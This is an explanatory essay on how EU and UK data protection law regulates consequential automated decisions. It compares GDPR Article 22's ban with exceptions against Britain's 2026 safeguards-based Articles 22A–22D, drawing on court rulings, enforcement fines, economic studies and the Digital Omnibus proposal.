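# Prohibition-based and safeguards-based rules for consequential automated decisions

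## The two designs and how they differ

Computer programs now decide or help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or a flat. Legislators who want to protect people from bad decisions of this kind can choose between two basic designs. A prohibition-based rule makes an activity unlawful unless an exception or approval covers it. A safeguards-based rule makes the activity lawful as long as stated protections are in place, such as an explanation or a human review on request.

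Data protection law contains both designs. Article 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is a ban with exceptions. The United Kingdom kept a copy of the GDPR when it left the EU, and the UK Parliament has since rewritten that article. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, dates the change to 5 February 2026 and describes it as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

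Decisions with no real human input are still rare in most of the economy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, reported in its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) that 1% of British businesses with digital personal data, and 10% of large firms, used such decisions in 2024.

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of £5,000. A program checks her income, bank records and repayment history, gives her a score and refuses her within seconds, without anyone at the lender looking at her file.

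The refusal is a consequential decision, meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as when an authority denies a visa or sets a tax bill. A refused loan usually doesn't change the applicant's legal rights, but it may determine whether she can repair the car she drives to work. On automated decision-making (ADM), the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists the automatic refusal of online credit as a similarly significant effect. A video service's choice of what to recommend next normally has neither effect.

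It is also a solely automated decision under Article 22A of the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, because it has no meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when a person with the information, time and authority to change the decision reviews it. In every case, the ICO expects the reviewer to act before the lender applies the decision, understand the system's limits and consider the data behind the score. Spot checks do not count, and neither does having designed the system. A refusal is still solely automated if an employee just clicks "confirm" on one every few seconds.

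A lender can therefore avoid these special rules altogether by having a person genuinely review each refusal. This is a mild case of displacement, the movement of activity to a product, place or legal category that a rule does not reach. According to the ICO, 55% of AI applications in British finance involved automated decision-making in 2024, but only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. Whether the special rules cover the rest depends largely on how real the human involvement is.

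### What the lender must do

Under a ban with exceptions, the lender needs an exception before the program scores anybody. Article 22 offers three: the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or the applicant has given explicit consent. No official checks the lender's choice of exception in advance.

A lender would most naturally rely on the contract exception. The ICO used a loan application as its example in *When can we carry out this type of processing?*, its guidance on the old British ban. The lender had to be able to show that the automated decision was a targeted and reasonable way to meet its obligations, and the least intrusive one. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank that reviewed European cases, concluded that credit scoring counts as a contractual necessity only if it relies on relevant information. Consent is harder to rely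 on because the request must explain that software alone will decide, and the applicant must be free to refuse. In practice, the lender must be able to have a person decide the applications of those who do.

While the program runs, the lender must stay within the exception it relies on. The lender also cannot base the decision on sensitive data, such as health records, unless it meets a further condition. After the refusal, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, explain her side and contest the result. But if the exception never applied, the refusal was unlawful from the start, even if the score was accurate and the review fair.

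A safeguards-based rule allows the lender to automate decisions by default, but the lender still needs one of the general legal grounds for using personal data, as it did under the ban. In *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026), the ICO describes the most flexible of these, "legitimate interests". To rely on it, the lender must name its purpose, show that automation is necessary for that purpose, and weigh the purpose against the effect on applicants. Speed and consistency alone do not make automation necessary. A lender that scores people systematically must also write an impact assessment, which sets out the risks and what it will do about them.

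In *What else do we need to consider?* (2026), the ICO advises staff to check a sample of the program's decisions for errors and bias once it is running, and to adjust or retrain the model where they find them. The lender has heavier duties when it refuses a loan. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the ICO suggests that the applicant may need to know what data the program used, what period the data covered and which risk factors it identified. She can supply facts that the program missed and have a trained person with the power to reverse the decision review her case. The lender must act on her challenge within a month, or within three months if the case is complex and it tells her the reason for the delay. This guidance is a draft, and the ICO's successor, the Information Commission, still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026) on 13 November.

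An applicant who is refused a loan has nearly the same rights under both designs. The designs differ in whether the lender needed a special reason to let software make the decision in the first place.

### Three kinds of prohibition

The loan example shows one kind of ban, but people who argue for or against "banning" automated decisions often mean a different kind.

A flat ban prohibits an activity under all conditions, and its effect depends on how close the nearest permitted alternative is. British law, for example, bars firms from taking solely automated consequential decisions in reliance on a "recognised legitimate interest", which is one of a list of purposes, including fraud prevention, that the law approves in advance. This narrow ban is absolute but easy to comply with, because the ICO expects a firm that screens for fraud to rely on ordinary legitimate interests instead.

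A ban with exceptions lets the user judge whether the conditions for an exception hold, whereas approval before use requires a regulator to accept the evidence in each case. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing the most capable AI models in this way, defines approval before use as a regime in which a firm cannot legally sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The proposal is modelled on American aircraft certification and the approval of drugs by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the loan example, the lender would have to send its scoring program and test results to an authority and get approval before using the program on the applicant.

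Evidence about one kind of rule does not carry over to another, because they work and fail in different ways. Approval before use forces somebody to run tests, and it needs a regulator with the staff to read the results. A ban with exceptions produces no test results, and it protects people only as far as firms judge their own position honestly or expect someone to check. We could therefore infer little about Article 22 from the success of drug approval, or about licensing from the failure of Article 22.

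Four questions separate the designs. The table answers them for the lender.

| Type of rule | Is the automated refusal lawful by default? | What must the lender prove? | When is the proof due? | What if the program changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | No | No proof would help | Never | Still unlawful |
| Ban with exceptions | No | That an exception fits | When someone asks, though the exception must exist before use | The exception carries over if the reason for it still holds |
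| Approval before use | No | That the program is safe and works, to a regulator's satisfaction | Before the first applicant | The new version may need a new approval |
| Safeguards | Yes | That the protections are in place | Mostly when someone asks or complains | The duties continue, with no outside check before use |

The lender carries the burden of proof under all of the designs, but what it must prove differs. Only approval before use requires it to convince an outsider that the program itself is good enough.

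The last column matters most for software. A lender might retrain its model every month. If each version needs approval, the lender has to wait or stop improving the model, unless the law says which changes are too small to need approval. A safeguards-based rule lets the lender use the new version the same day, but applicants may be the first to find a fault in it.

### False approval and false refusal

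Any rule that approves some things and refuses others will produce both false approvals, which let through things that turn out to do more harm than good, and false refusals, which block or delay things that would have done more good than harm.

False approvals tend to be visible. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill shipped a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. *Certified Safe* recounts that doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, a laboratory found a poisonous solvent in the medicine about a month after it was shipped, and more than 100 people had died by the time FDA staff had retrieved the rest. The law did not yet require a regulator to approve the drug, but this counts as a false approval because the rules allowed its sale. The deaths occurred despite a short detection lag, which is the time between a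 harmful product coming into use and its being stopped. The following year, Congress required evidence of safety before sale.

False refusals leave much less evidence than false approvals. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and the program accepts 700, of whom 35 default. The lender knows who all 35 are. If 200 of the 300 people it refused would have repaid, the lender has no record of those mistakes, because none of them received a loan to repay. The woman in the example cannot show that she was one of the 200.

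The same thing happens when the law keeps out a better program. A program that would have correctly rated her a good risk may be awaiting approval, or no exception may cover it. She does not know it exists, and nobody will complain to the authority about the loan it would have granted. But an official who approves a bad program can expect press coverage, which gives regulators a reason to lean towards refusal.

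The hidden number can be estimated. A lender can grant loans to a few randomly chosen applicants its program would reject and see how many repay. Researchers can compare two countries when one admits a product years before the other. Without such an estimate, a clean safety record is only half of the evidence. *Certified Safe* calls aircraft certification remarkably successful because two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That record is impressive, although pilots and maintenance crews deserve part of the credit. But it counts only one kind of error and leaves out aircraft that nobody built because certification cost too much.

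Safeguards can also cause false refusals. If the duties are expensive enough to meet, a firm will drop a useful product that it was allowed to sell.

### Design is not strictness

A safeguards-based rule can be stricter than a prohibition. Strictness depends on how many decisions a rule covers, how wide its exceptions are, how demanding its duties are and whether anyone enforces them. For example, a rule that allowed automated refusals only with a yearly outside audit and a human review of every rejected applicant within a day would burden a lender far more than a ban that lifts whenever the applicant ticks a consent box.

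When regulators first interpreted Article 22, the finance industry groups UK Finance and AFME objected separately to reading it as a prohibition, to the wide scope of "significant effect" and to the narrow interpretation of the exemptions (*Response to draft Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, 2017). Only the first objection concerns the rule's design. If the regulators had read the exemptions generously, the prohibition might have restricted banks very little. The law firm Keystone Law says businesses lobbied to change the old British rule, often without realising that automated decisions had never been illegal and only needed human oversight in some circumstances.

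The new British rule, by contrast, is more permissive in design, but Slaughter and May, another law firm, thinks the ICO's new examples may bring a broader range of decisions under it, including "nudges" to teenagers and dynamic pricing.

Most laws mix the two designs. Article 22 includes safeguards within its ban, and the British safeguards-based rule also contains prohibitions. Besides the flat ban described above, it prohibits solely automated consequential decisions that use sensitive data unless certain conditions hold. In the EU, new consumer credit rules add a second layer of protection for borrowers. Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) dates these rules to 20 November 2026, with differences between countries. According to the European Parliament's summary, they give a borrower the right to human intervention whenever the check on her creditworthiness involves automated processing,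 so a lender cannot avoid the requirement by adding a human reviewer. A single loan refusal in the EU can thus fall under both a ban with exceptions and a safeguards-based rule, which would make it hard to tell which was responsible if refusals became fairer.

### Comparing rules across fields

Three measures apply to banks, drug companies and trading firms alike. Compliance cost is the money, staff and waiting time needed to operate lawfully. Enforcement outcome is whether the authorities found violations, how long that took and whether the harmful practice stopped, so a large fine is a poor outcome if the practice continues unchanged. The effect on innovation is the hardest to measure, because it includes products that never appeared, and because products that seem lost may have moved to another country or been given another legal label.

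Medicines and automated trading are useful evidence even though neither involves decisions about individuals, mainly because data protection has so little evidence of its own. The British switch is less than a year old, and neither version of the GDPR rule requires a regulator to approve a scoring program before a lender uses it. Since 1938, the United States has required evidence of safety before a new drug can be sold. Automated trading adds an example of software that acts quickly without anyone approving each step. In both fields, the regulator knows much less about a product than the firm does and has to choose between checking it first and correcting problems later.

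The comparison is limited because a clinical trial can measure whether a drug harms the people who take it, but not whether a decision was explained to someone or whether anyone heard their response. The woman whose loan the software refused may have a complaint even if the score was correct, because nobody told her the reason or listened to her answer.

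## The European Union's Article 22: a ban with exceptions

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind Article 22 to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from relying on automated processing alone when assessing someone's behaviour. A 1995 EU directive extended the principle to other decisions. The GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, kept this principle and added an explicit reference to profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan.

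### The text, clause by clause

The article's first paragraph gives people a right "not to be subject to" solely automated consequential decisions, and the second contains the exceptions for contracts, laws and explicit consent. Most of the argument about the contract exception concerns the word "necessary". On a strict reading, automation is not necessary if a lender could have asked an employee to decide, as almost every lender could. On a looser reading, a large volume of applications is enough to make automation necessary. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, leaned towards the looser reading in one example from its 2017 guidelines. It accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for a job might need software to sift out the irrelevant ones.

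The exception for laws lets each member state permit decisions that the ban would otherwise cover, provided that the law also protects the people affected. Germany, for instance, allows insurers to settle a claim automatically if they grant what the customer asked for. A practice can therefore be lawful in one member state but not in another.

The third paragraph gives people the right to human intervention and the right to contest the decision when a firm relies on a contract or on consent. It does not mention an explanation, which appears only in recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble. The recital helps judges interpret the law but is not binding by itself. For years, lawyers disputed whether a right to an explanation existed.

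The fourth paragraph restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity, religion, political opinions and trade union membership. The contract exception is not enough for these decisions. A firm needs either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases it must protect the person's interests. A life insurer therefore cannot let software decide on the basis of medical records just because the customer applied for a policy. Lenders can also become subject to this rule unintentionally, because bank statements may show payments to a clinic or a union. The EU Court of Justice held in 2022 that data may count as sensitive if someone can infer a sensitive fact from them.

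A firm that breaches Article 22 can be fined under the GDPR's higher tier, up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger.

### A ban or a right to object

The wording of the first paragraph left open whether a "right not to be subject to" a decision is a prohibition that binds every firm from the start or a right that has no effect until someone invokes it.

Whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right to object determines which of the two basic designs it belongs to. Suppose a lender's software refuses 10,000 applicants, no exception applies, and 50 applicants object. If the article is a prohibition, the lender has broken the law 10,000 times. If it is a right to object, it is a safeguards-based rule with an opt-out, and the lender has to reconsider the 50 cases but has done nothing wrong in the other 9,950.

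The text of Article 22 supports reading it as a right to object. It is worded as a right, and it is in the chapter on the rights of individuals, in a section whose title begins "Right to object". *The right to object to automated individual decisions* (Tosoni, 2021) defends this reading at length, and the finance industry's 2017 objection took the same position. The Working Party read the article as a prohibition, and its better argument came from the article's structure. Under the exceptions, people can already ask for a human to intervene. If people outside the exceptions could also do no more than ask, the exceptions would make very little difference, and the legislators would have had little reason to write them.

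The Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells this score to banks, landlords and shops. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that the bank, rather than SCHUFA, had made the decision.

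The Court rejected that argument. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the bank would owe the applicant an explanation but would not know how the score was produced, while the bureau would know but owe her nothing. In its reasoning, the Court also stated that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle, and that a breach "does not need to be invoked individually".

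That sentence settles the dispute for national courts but creates a new difficulty for credit bureaus. A bureau now needs an exception of its own, and it usually has no contract with the people it scores. Consent is awkward for the same reasons it is for lenders. That leaves a national law, and the Court shared the German judges' doubts about whether Germany's provision on scoring was good enough. Whether the ban applies to a bureau at all now depends on how heavily its customers rely on the score, which the bureau does not control. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. If that is true, most of its scoring falls outside the article, but a regulator would have to examine how each bank uses the score to confirm it.

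### What counts as an explanation

The Court of Justice ended the argument over explanations on 27 February 2025, when it decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated check by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the bureau had reached that result.

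The Court based its answer on Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. According to the Court, the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could understand it. A detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough either. The Court suggested that a firm might tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

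Such an explanation could be quite short for the woman who was refused a loan. To use invented figures, the lender might tell her that two missed payments in the past year lowered her score from 540 to 470, that its threshold was 500, and that her income made almost no difference. She could then check whether she had missed the payments, which she could not do if the lender said only that it "considers payment history and income."

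This is easier with a simple points system, because the lender can read the effect of each fact from the table. With a complex model, the lender has to rerun the application with altered data, and several different changes might each have turned the refusal into an acceptance. The Court did not specify which change the lender must report, so a lender could give a true answer that is not the most useful one.

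Firms had often cited trade secrecy to refuse to disclose information. The Court still allows this defence, but firms no longer decide whether it succeeds. A firm that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests in that case. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

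### Enforcement

No official count of decisions under Article 22 exists. The closest substitute is the Future of Privacy Forum's 2022 review, which drew on just over 70 documents from the GDPR's first four years, including guidelines and opinions as well as judgments and enforcement decisions. National authorities handle many thousands of complaints a year, so the article has been a small part of their work. A low count could mean that firms comply, that few firms fully automate their decisions, or that nobody checks for violations.

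Fines over automated decisions have ranged from a few hundred thousand euros to several hundred million. The main ones are listed below. Most also cover other breaches, such as failing to inform people properly or collecting too much data, so only part of each of those fines relates to the automated decision.

| Year | Authority | Firm and practice | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Italy | Foodinho: software ranked couriers and gave out shifts | €2.6 million |
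| 2021 | Italy | Deliveroo: software assigned orders and shifts to couriers | €2.5 million |
| 2023 | Berlin | A bank: unexplained automatic refusal of a credit card | €300,000 |
| 2024 | Italy | Foodinho: automatic blocking and deactivation of couriers | €5 million |
| 2025 | Hamburg | A finance company: unexplained automatic refusals of credit cards | €492,000 |
| 2026 | Netherlands | Uber: automatic suspension and deactivation of drivers | €824.99 million |

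Foodinho, owned by the delivery company Glovo, had about 19,000 couriers in Italy at the time of the first decision. Its system scored them on customer ratings, speed and availability, and let those with higher scores choose their shifts first. The Italian authority accepted that the couriers' contracts might justify automation, but found that Foodinho had not given them the human intervention and the means of contesting a decision that Article 22(3) requires. The authority began its second investigation after a courier died in a road accident and the platform sent him an automatic message saying his account was closed. By then the company had more than 35,000 couriers. The second fine, three years after the first, was larger and for the same kind of practice, so the first had evidently done little to deter the company.

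In the German cases, the authorities objected to the lack of adequate explanation, not to automated refusals as such. The Hamburg company had turned down credit card applications from customers with good credit records and had not given them adequate reasons when they asked why. The Berlin bank had done much the same to a customer with a high income. These fines enforced the safeguards within the ban, so a safeguards-based rule could also have led to them.

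The largest case, in which the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026, concerned the ban itself. The European Data Protection Board's official notice, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, lists Article 22 and the duty to inform people as the legal basis. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, ranks the fine as the second-largest ever under European privacy law. It is about 75 times the other five in the table combined. Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered Uber's conduct between 2018 and 2022.

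This enforcement outcome is mixed. Other platforms will notice a fine this large, but it came eight years after the start of the period under investigation and four years after its end, a very long delay for a driver who lost his income in 2018. The money goes to the state. Uber has appealed, and three earlier Dutch fines against the company also remain unresolved (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

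Drivers who went to court themselves got an answer sooner. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. It found that Ola had used software alone to deduct money from drivers' earnings for trips the company considered invalid, and ordered Ola to explain how. But it dismissed the claims of drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that a specialist team examined such cases and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account, and the court accepted this as human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown what these employees did or what qualified them to do it, and considered their part in most of the decisions little more than symbolic. When Uber still did not give two of the drivers the information they were due, the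 District Court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

The involvement of Uber's employees thus kept the case outside Article 22 for two years, until a higher court asked for evidence of what they had done. Nobody knows how often this happens, because courts and authorities see only the cases in which someone has complained, and a person who receives a refusal with an employee's name on it has little reason to suspect that software made the decision. The Future of Privacy Forum found that when authorities do investigate, they look at the whole organisation, including reporting lines and staff training, so an employee's name alone does not satisfy them.

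The answer is less clear for Austria's public employment service, which planned to use a program that estimated each jobseeker's chances of finding work and sorted people into groups that would receive different amounts of help. The data protection authority banned it in 2020, but a court lifted the ban on the ground that advisers made the final decision. In December 2023, two weeks after *SCHUFA*, Austria's highest administrative court overturned that judgment and told the lower court to examine how strongly the advisers relied on the estimate. *SCHUFA* therefore weakens the defence that a person nominally reviewed the decision, because a score can count as the decision even if a person signs the letter. It also makes the law harder to apply, since the same software may be lawful in one office and unlawful in another, depending on how often advisers depart from its estimate.

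### What the economic studies measured

Of the three measures that apply across fields, evidence on Article 22 is most limited for compliance cost and innovation. Economists have studied the GDPR intensively, but they have measured the effects of the whole regulation, including its rules on consent, data storage, security and individual rights. None of the best-known studies isolates the effects of Article 22.

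In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the regulation took effect. By modelling how the market would have developed without the GDPR, they estimate that consumers lost about a third of the value they got from apps in the long run.

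Many of the apps that disappeared had hardly any users, and deleting an abandoned torch app that collected people's contacts may well have been a gain. Janssen and colleagues have a good answer for new apps, which is that developers cannot tell beforehand which will succeed, so if half as many enter the market, some of the missing ones would have become popular. Those apps are false refusals in the sense used here, and the study is one of the few attempts to count them. Its comparison is weak because developers everywhere sell to Europeans through the same store, which left no unaffected group to compare against, and because Google tightened its own requirements for apps in the same year.

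*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from July 2017 to September 2018. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% after the GDPR took effect, and the average amount per deal fell by 39.6%. But the study covers only about four months under the new law, so the drop could have come from investors who were waiting to see how strictly authorities would apply it or from investors who had given up on Europe. American start-ups with European customers also had to comply, which would make the true effect larger than the measured one.

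*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence of what firms did. It uses records from a large cloud computing provider to compare European customers with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than they would have if they had kept pace with the Americans. The paper calculates that the regulation acted like a 20% rise in the cost of data. This is the closest thing to a compliance cost in the literature, but it counts deleting unneeded data as a loss, even though that was one of the law's aims.

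Other researchers have disputed the size of the damage or how to count it. Aridor, Che and Salz found in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2020) that online travel sites could observe 12.5% fewer visitors after the GDPR but could follow the remaining ones for longer. This made each remaining visitor more valuable to advertisers and offset part of the loss. In *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation* (2022), a review of the field, Johnson warned that a clean control group is hard to find because the GDPR also has effects outside Europe. The French data protection authority, CNIL, objects that economists count costs to firms and neglect the benefits. In 2025 it estimated that the duty to tell people about data breaches had prevented between €90 million and €219 million of losses from identity theft in France. CNIL was defending a law it enforces, but it is right that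 economists have neglected the benefits.

Article 22 can explain very little of this. Most apps don't make consequential decisions about people, and a firm that stores less data is usually responding to the rules on consent or retention. If the ban on automated decisions had caused much of the damage, the losses should be concentrated in lending, insurance and recruitment, which these studies were not designed to test. The number of lost apps is therefore a poor reason to replace Article 22 with safeguards, because it mostly reflects effects unrelated to Article 22.

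### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the Commission said the whole package would save €5 billion by 2029.

The Commission's text dropped the phrase about a right not to be subject to automated decisions and allowed a consequential decision to be solely automated "only where" it fell under the contract, law or consent exception. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reprints this wording. Rijo sees it as an attempt to move away from reading Article 22 as a prohibition. The tone is certainly friendlier to automation, but the text still bans solely automated consequential decisions outside the listed exceptions, arguably more clearly than the original.

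The more important change would have let automation count as necessary under the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision. This would have settled the argument over the word "necessary" in lenders' favour. A lender would no longer have had to explain why it did not employ more staff, although it would still have had to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective systems. The ban would have kept its design but become much easier for most private firms to satisfy.

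The Council, where member state governments negotiate, dropped the rewrite from its first draft of February 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had seen the rewrite as weakening one of the GDPR's main safeguards. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* notes with approval that the proposal was "no longer present".

The easier test returned in a milder form in April, when the Council's presidency, the government that chairs its meetings, circulated a second compromise. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that this text preserves "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions", as several governments had demanded. But recital 38 contains the Commission's clarification that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to make it. The easier test thus moved from the article to the preamble. A lender could cite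 the recital in court, and the court would probably take it seriously, but the recital could not override the article. Supporters of reform disliked this way of legislating. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complains that the reform "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and leaves the interpretation to the regulators whose strict readings had caused the problem.

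The governments had planned to settle their position on the whole package in June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Czech IT association AAVIT. Ambassadors failed to reach an agreement on 7 October but reached one on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany had wanted, among other things, an assessment of the likely effects first.

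The governments did not fight over automated decisions in the 179-page mandate. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes disputes over trade secrets, cookies and the definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, outlines the main changes to the GDPR, including new rules on sensitive data in AI training, but does not mention Article 22. Most likely, the April solution survived, with the ban intact in the article and the easier contract test in the recital. If so, a lender would face less legal risk when it relies on the contract exception, and its duties would otherwise stay the same.

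The European Parliament has not yet adopted the position it needs to begin negotiations with the Council. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since had more than 1,000 amendments to consider. The privacy group noyb rated 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party, Parliament's largest group, as weakening privacy, so the committees' draft may change. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027. Until the two institutions agree on a text and it takes effect, Article 22 applies as the Court interpreted it in *SCHUFA*.

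## The United Kingdom's 2026 switch from a ban to safeguards

The EU is debating whether to make one exception to its ban easier to use. Britain has gone further. Since 5 February 2026, firms there have not needed an exception for most automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British copy of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D.

### The four articles

Under Article 22A, the rules apply to consequential decisions made with no "meaningful human involvement". The old article did not contain that phrase, although the ICO had long told firms that rubber-stamping did not count as human involvement. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, so a hiring manager who has seen only a suitability score has a weaker claim to meaningful involvement than one who has read the application.

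Article 22B contains what remains of the ban. Besides the narrow flat ban on relying on a recognised legitimate interest, it prohibits solely automated consequential decisions that use sensitive data unless one of two conditions is met, which is very close to the old rule. One condition is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The other is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and in either case a substantial public interest justifies using the sensitive data. The article applies even if the decision rests only "partly" on such data, so one health question among fifty others is enough.

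Under the four safeguards in Article 22C, a firm must give people information about the decisions it has taken about them, let them make representations (put their side of the case), let them obtain human intervention, and let them contest the result. The old article named the last three but not the first. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026), under the ICO's draft guidance the information should be about the actual outcome, so a firm cannot just repeat its privacy notice. Information is the only safeguard that reaches everybody, because the other three depend on the person acting.

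Article 22D lets ministers adjust the scheme by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers can add to the safeguards but cannot amend Article 22C. They can also declare that a certain kind of human involvement is, or is not, meaningful. This second power matters more, because declaring a brief check meaningful would remove the safeguards from every decision that received one, without amending Article 22C.

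The Act sets different rules for the police and intelligence services. Police may withhold the safeguards where, for example, they would prejudice an investigation, provided that a person genuinely reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision is not entirely automated if the process gives a human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Having an official routinely confirm decisions without examining them would probably satisfy this test but not the one in Article 22A.

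### A graduate scheme under both texts

The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, draft guidance from the time of the old ban, contains a useful example. A financial firm receives 20,000 applications for its graduate roles and buys software to remove candidates who do not meet its minimum criteria. The software is 99.9% accurate, so the firm expects it to remove 20 suitable people by mistake. (Few real tools are that good. At 95% accuracy there would be 1,000 errors.)

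Under the old text, the firm needed an exception before the software could reject anybody. The ICO's *Lawful basis*, a chapter of its 2026 study of recruitment, explains why employers could rarely find one. Candidates who fear that refusing consent will end their application do not consent freely. One employer told candidates who refused consent to email a reason, and its recruitment team then phoned them to discuss it. In the ICO's view, the contract exception became available only once a candidate had accepted an offer, because an employer that is still shortlisting does not know whom it will hire. In practice, then, the firm had to have a person consider every application, which would take 1,000 hours at three minutes each.

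The EU's regulators had interpreted the same words less strictly in their 2017 recruitment example. Much of the British rule's strictness towards recruiters therefore came from the ICO's interpretation. Parliament could have kept the ban and helped recruiters by widening the contract exception, as the European Commission later proposed.

Under the new text, the firm can rely on its legitimate interests, under the same conditions as a lender. It must either keep sensitive data, such as answers about disability, away from the software or meet the conditions of Article 22B. If the software rejects 15,000 people, the firm must tell each of them about the decision and give them a way to challenge it. If 1% challenge it and each review takes half an hour, the firm spends 75 hours on reviews instead of 1,000 on reading.

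The saving is large, but those reviews help the 20 wrongly rejected people only if they are among the 150 who complain. If they complain at the same rate as everybody else, the most likely number of them to get a review is zero. The ICO says the firm should tell candidates that the software removes only people who miss the criteria, so that anyone who meets them will recognise the mistake. That could work well for criteria such as a degree or a language certificate, but a candidate who scored badly for "adaptability" has nothing to check the score against.

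One per cent may even be too high. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* reports that when the regulator asked employers how often rejected candidates queried or contested a decision, they almost always said it was rare. The regulator could not tell why. Candidates may accept the result, or they may not know that software produced it, and these explanations have opposite implications for the new rule.

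Some candidates do not get the safeguards. The ICO's *Key findings* describes "kill questions", yes-or-no questions that filter out applicants who lack, for example, the right to work in Britain. The regulator considers that such a filter applies a fixed rule without evaluating anyone, so its output is not a "decision". If all the firm's minimum criteria are of this kind, its software may fall outside Articles 22A to 22D. In that case, even a candidate rejected because of a wrongly recorded answer would not get the safeguards.

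### What the official savings measure

The government estimated in its impact assessment of the bill that the reform would save businesses about £4.7 million a year in legal advice on using AI. The ICO says in its draft assessment of the new guidance that this estimate is based on a 20% reduction in legal costs, which implies that businesses spent about £23.5 million a year on this advice before the change.

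The regulator attributes this saving inconsistently. In a footnote, it says the £4.7 million comes from "the legislative reforms themselves, not from ICO guidance". But its table of the guidance's costs and benefits includes the same sum as a benefit to firms that read the guidance, and in another table it rates the guidance's contribution to the reduced need for legal advice as medium. Adding the two assessments together would count the saving twice.

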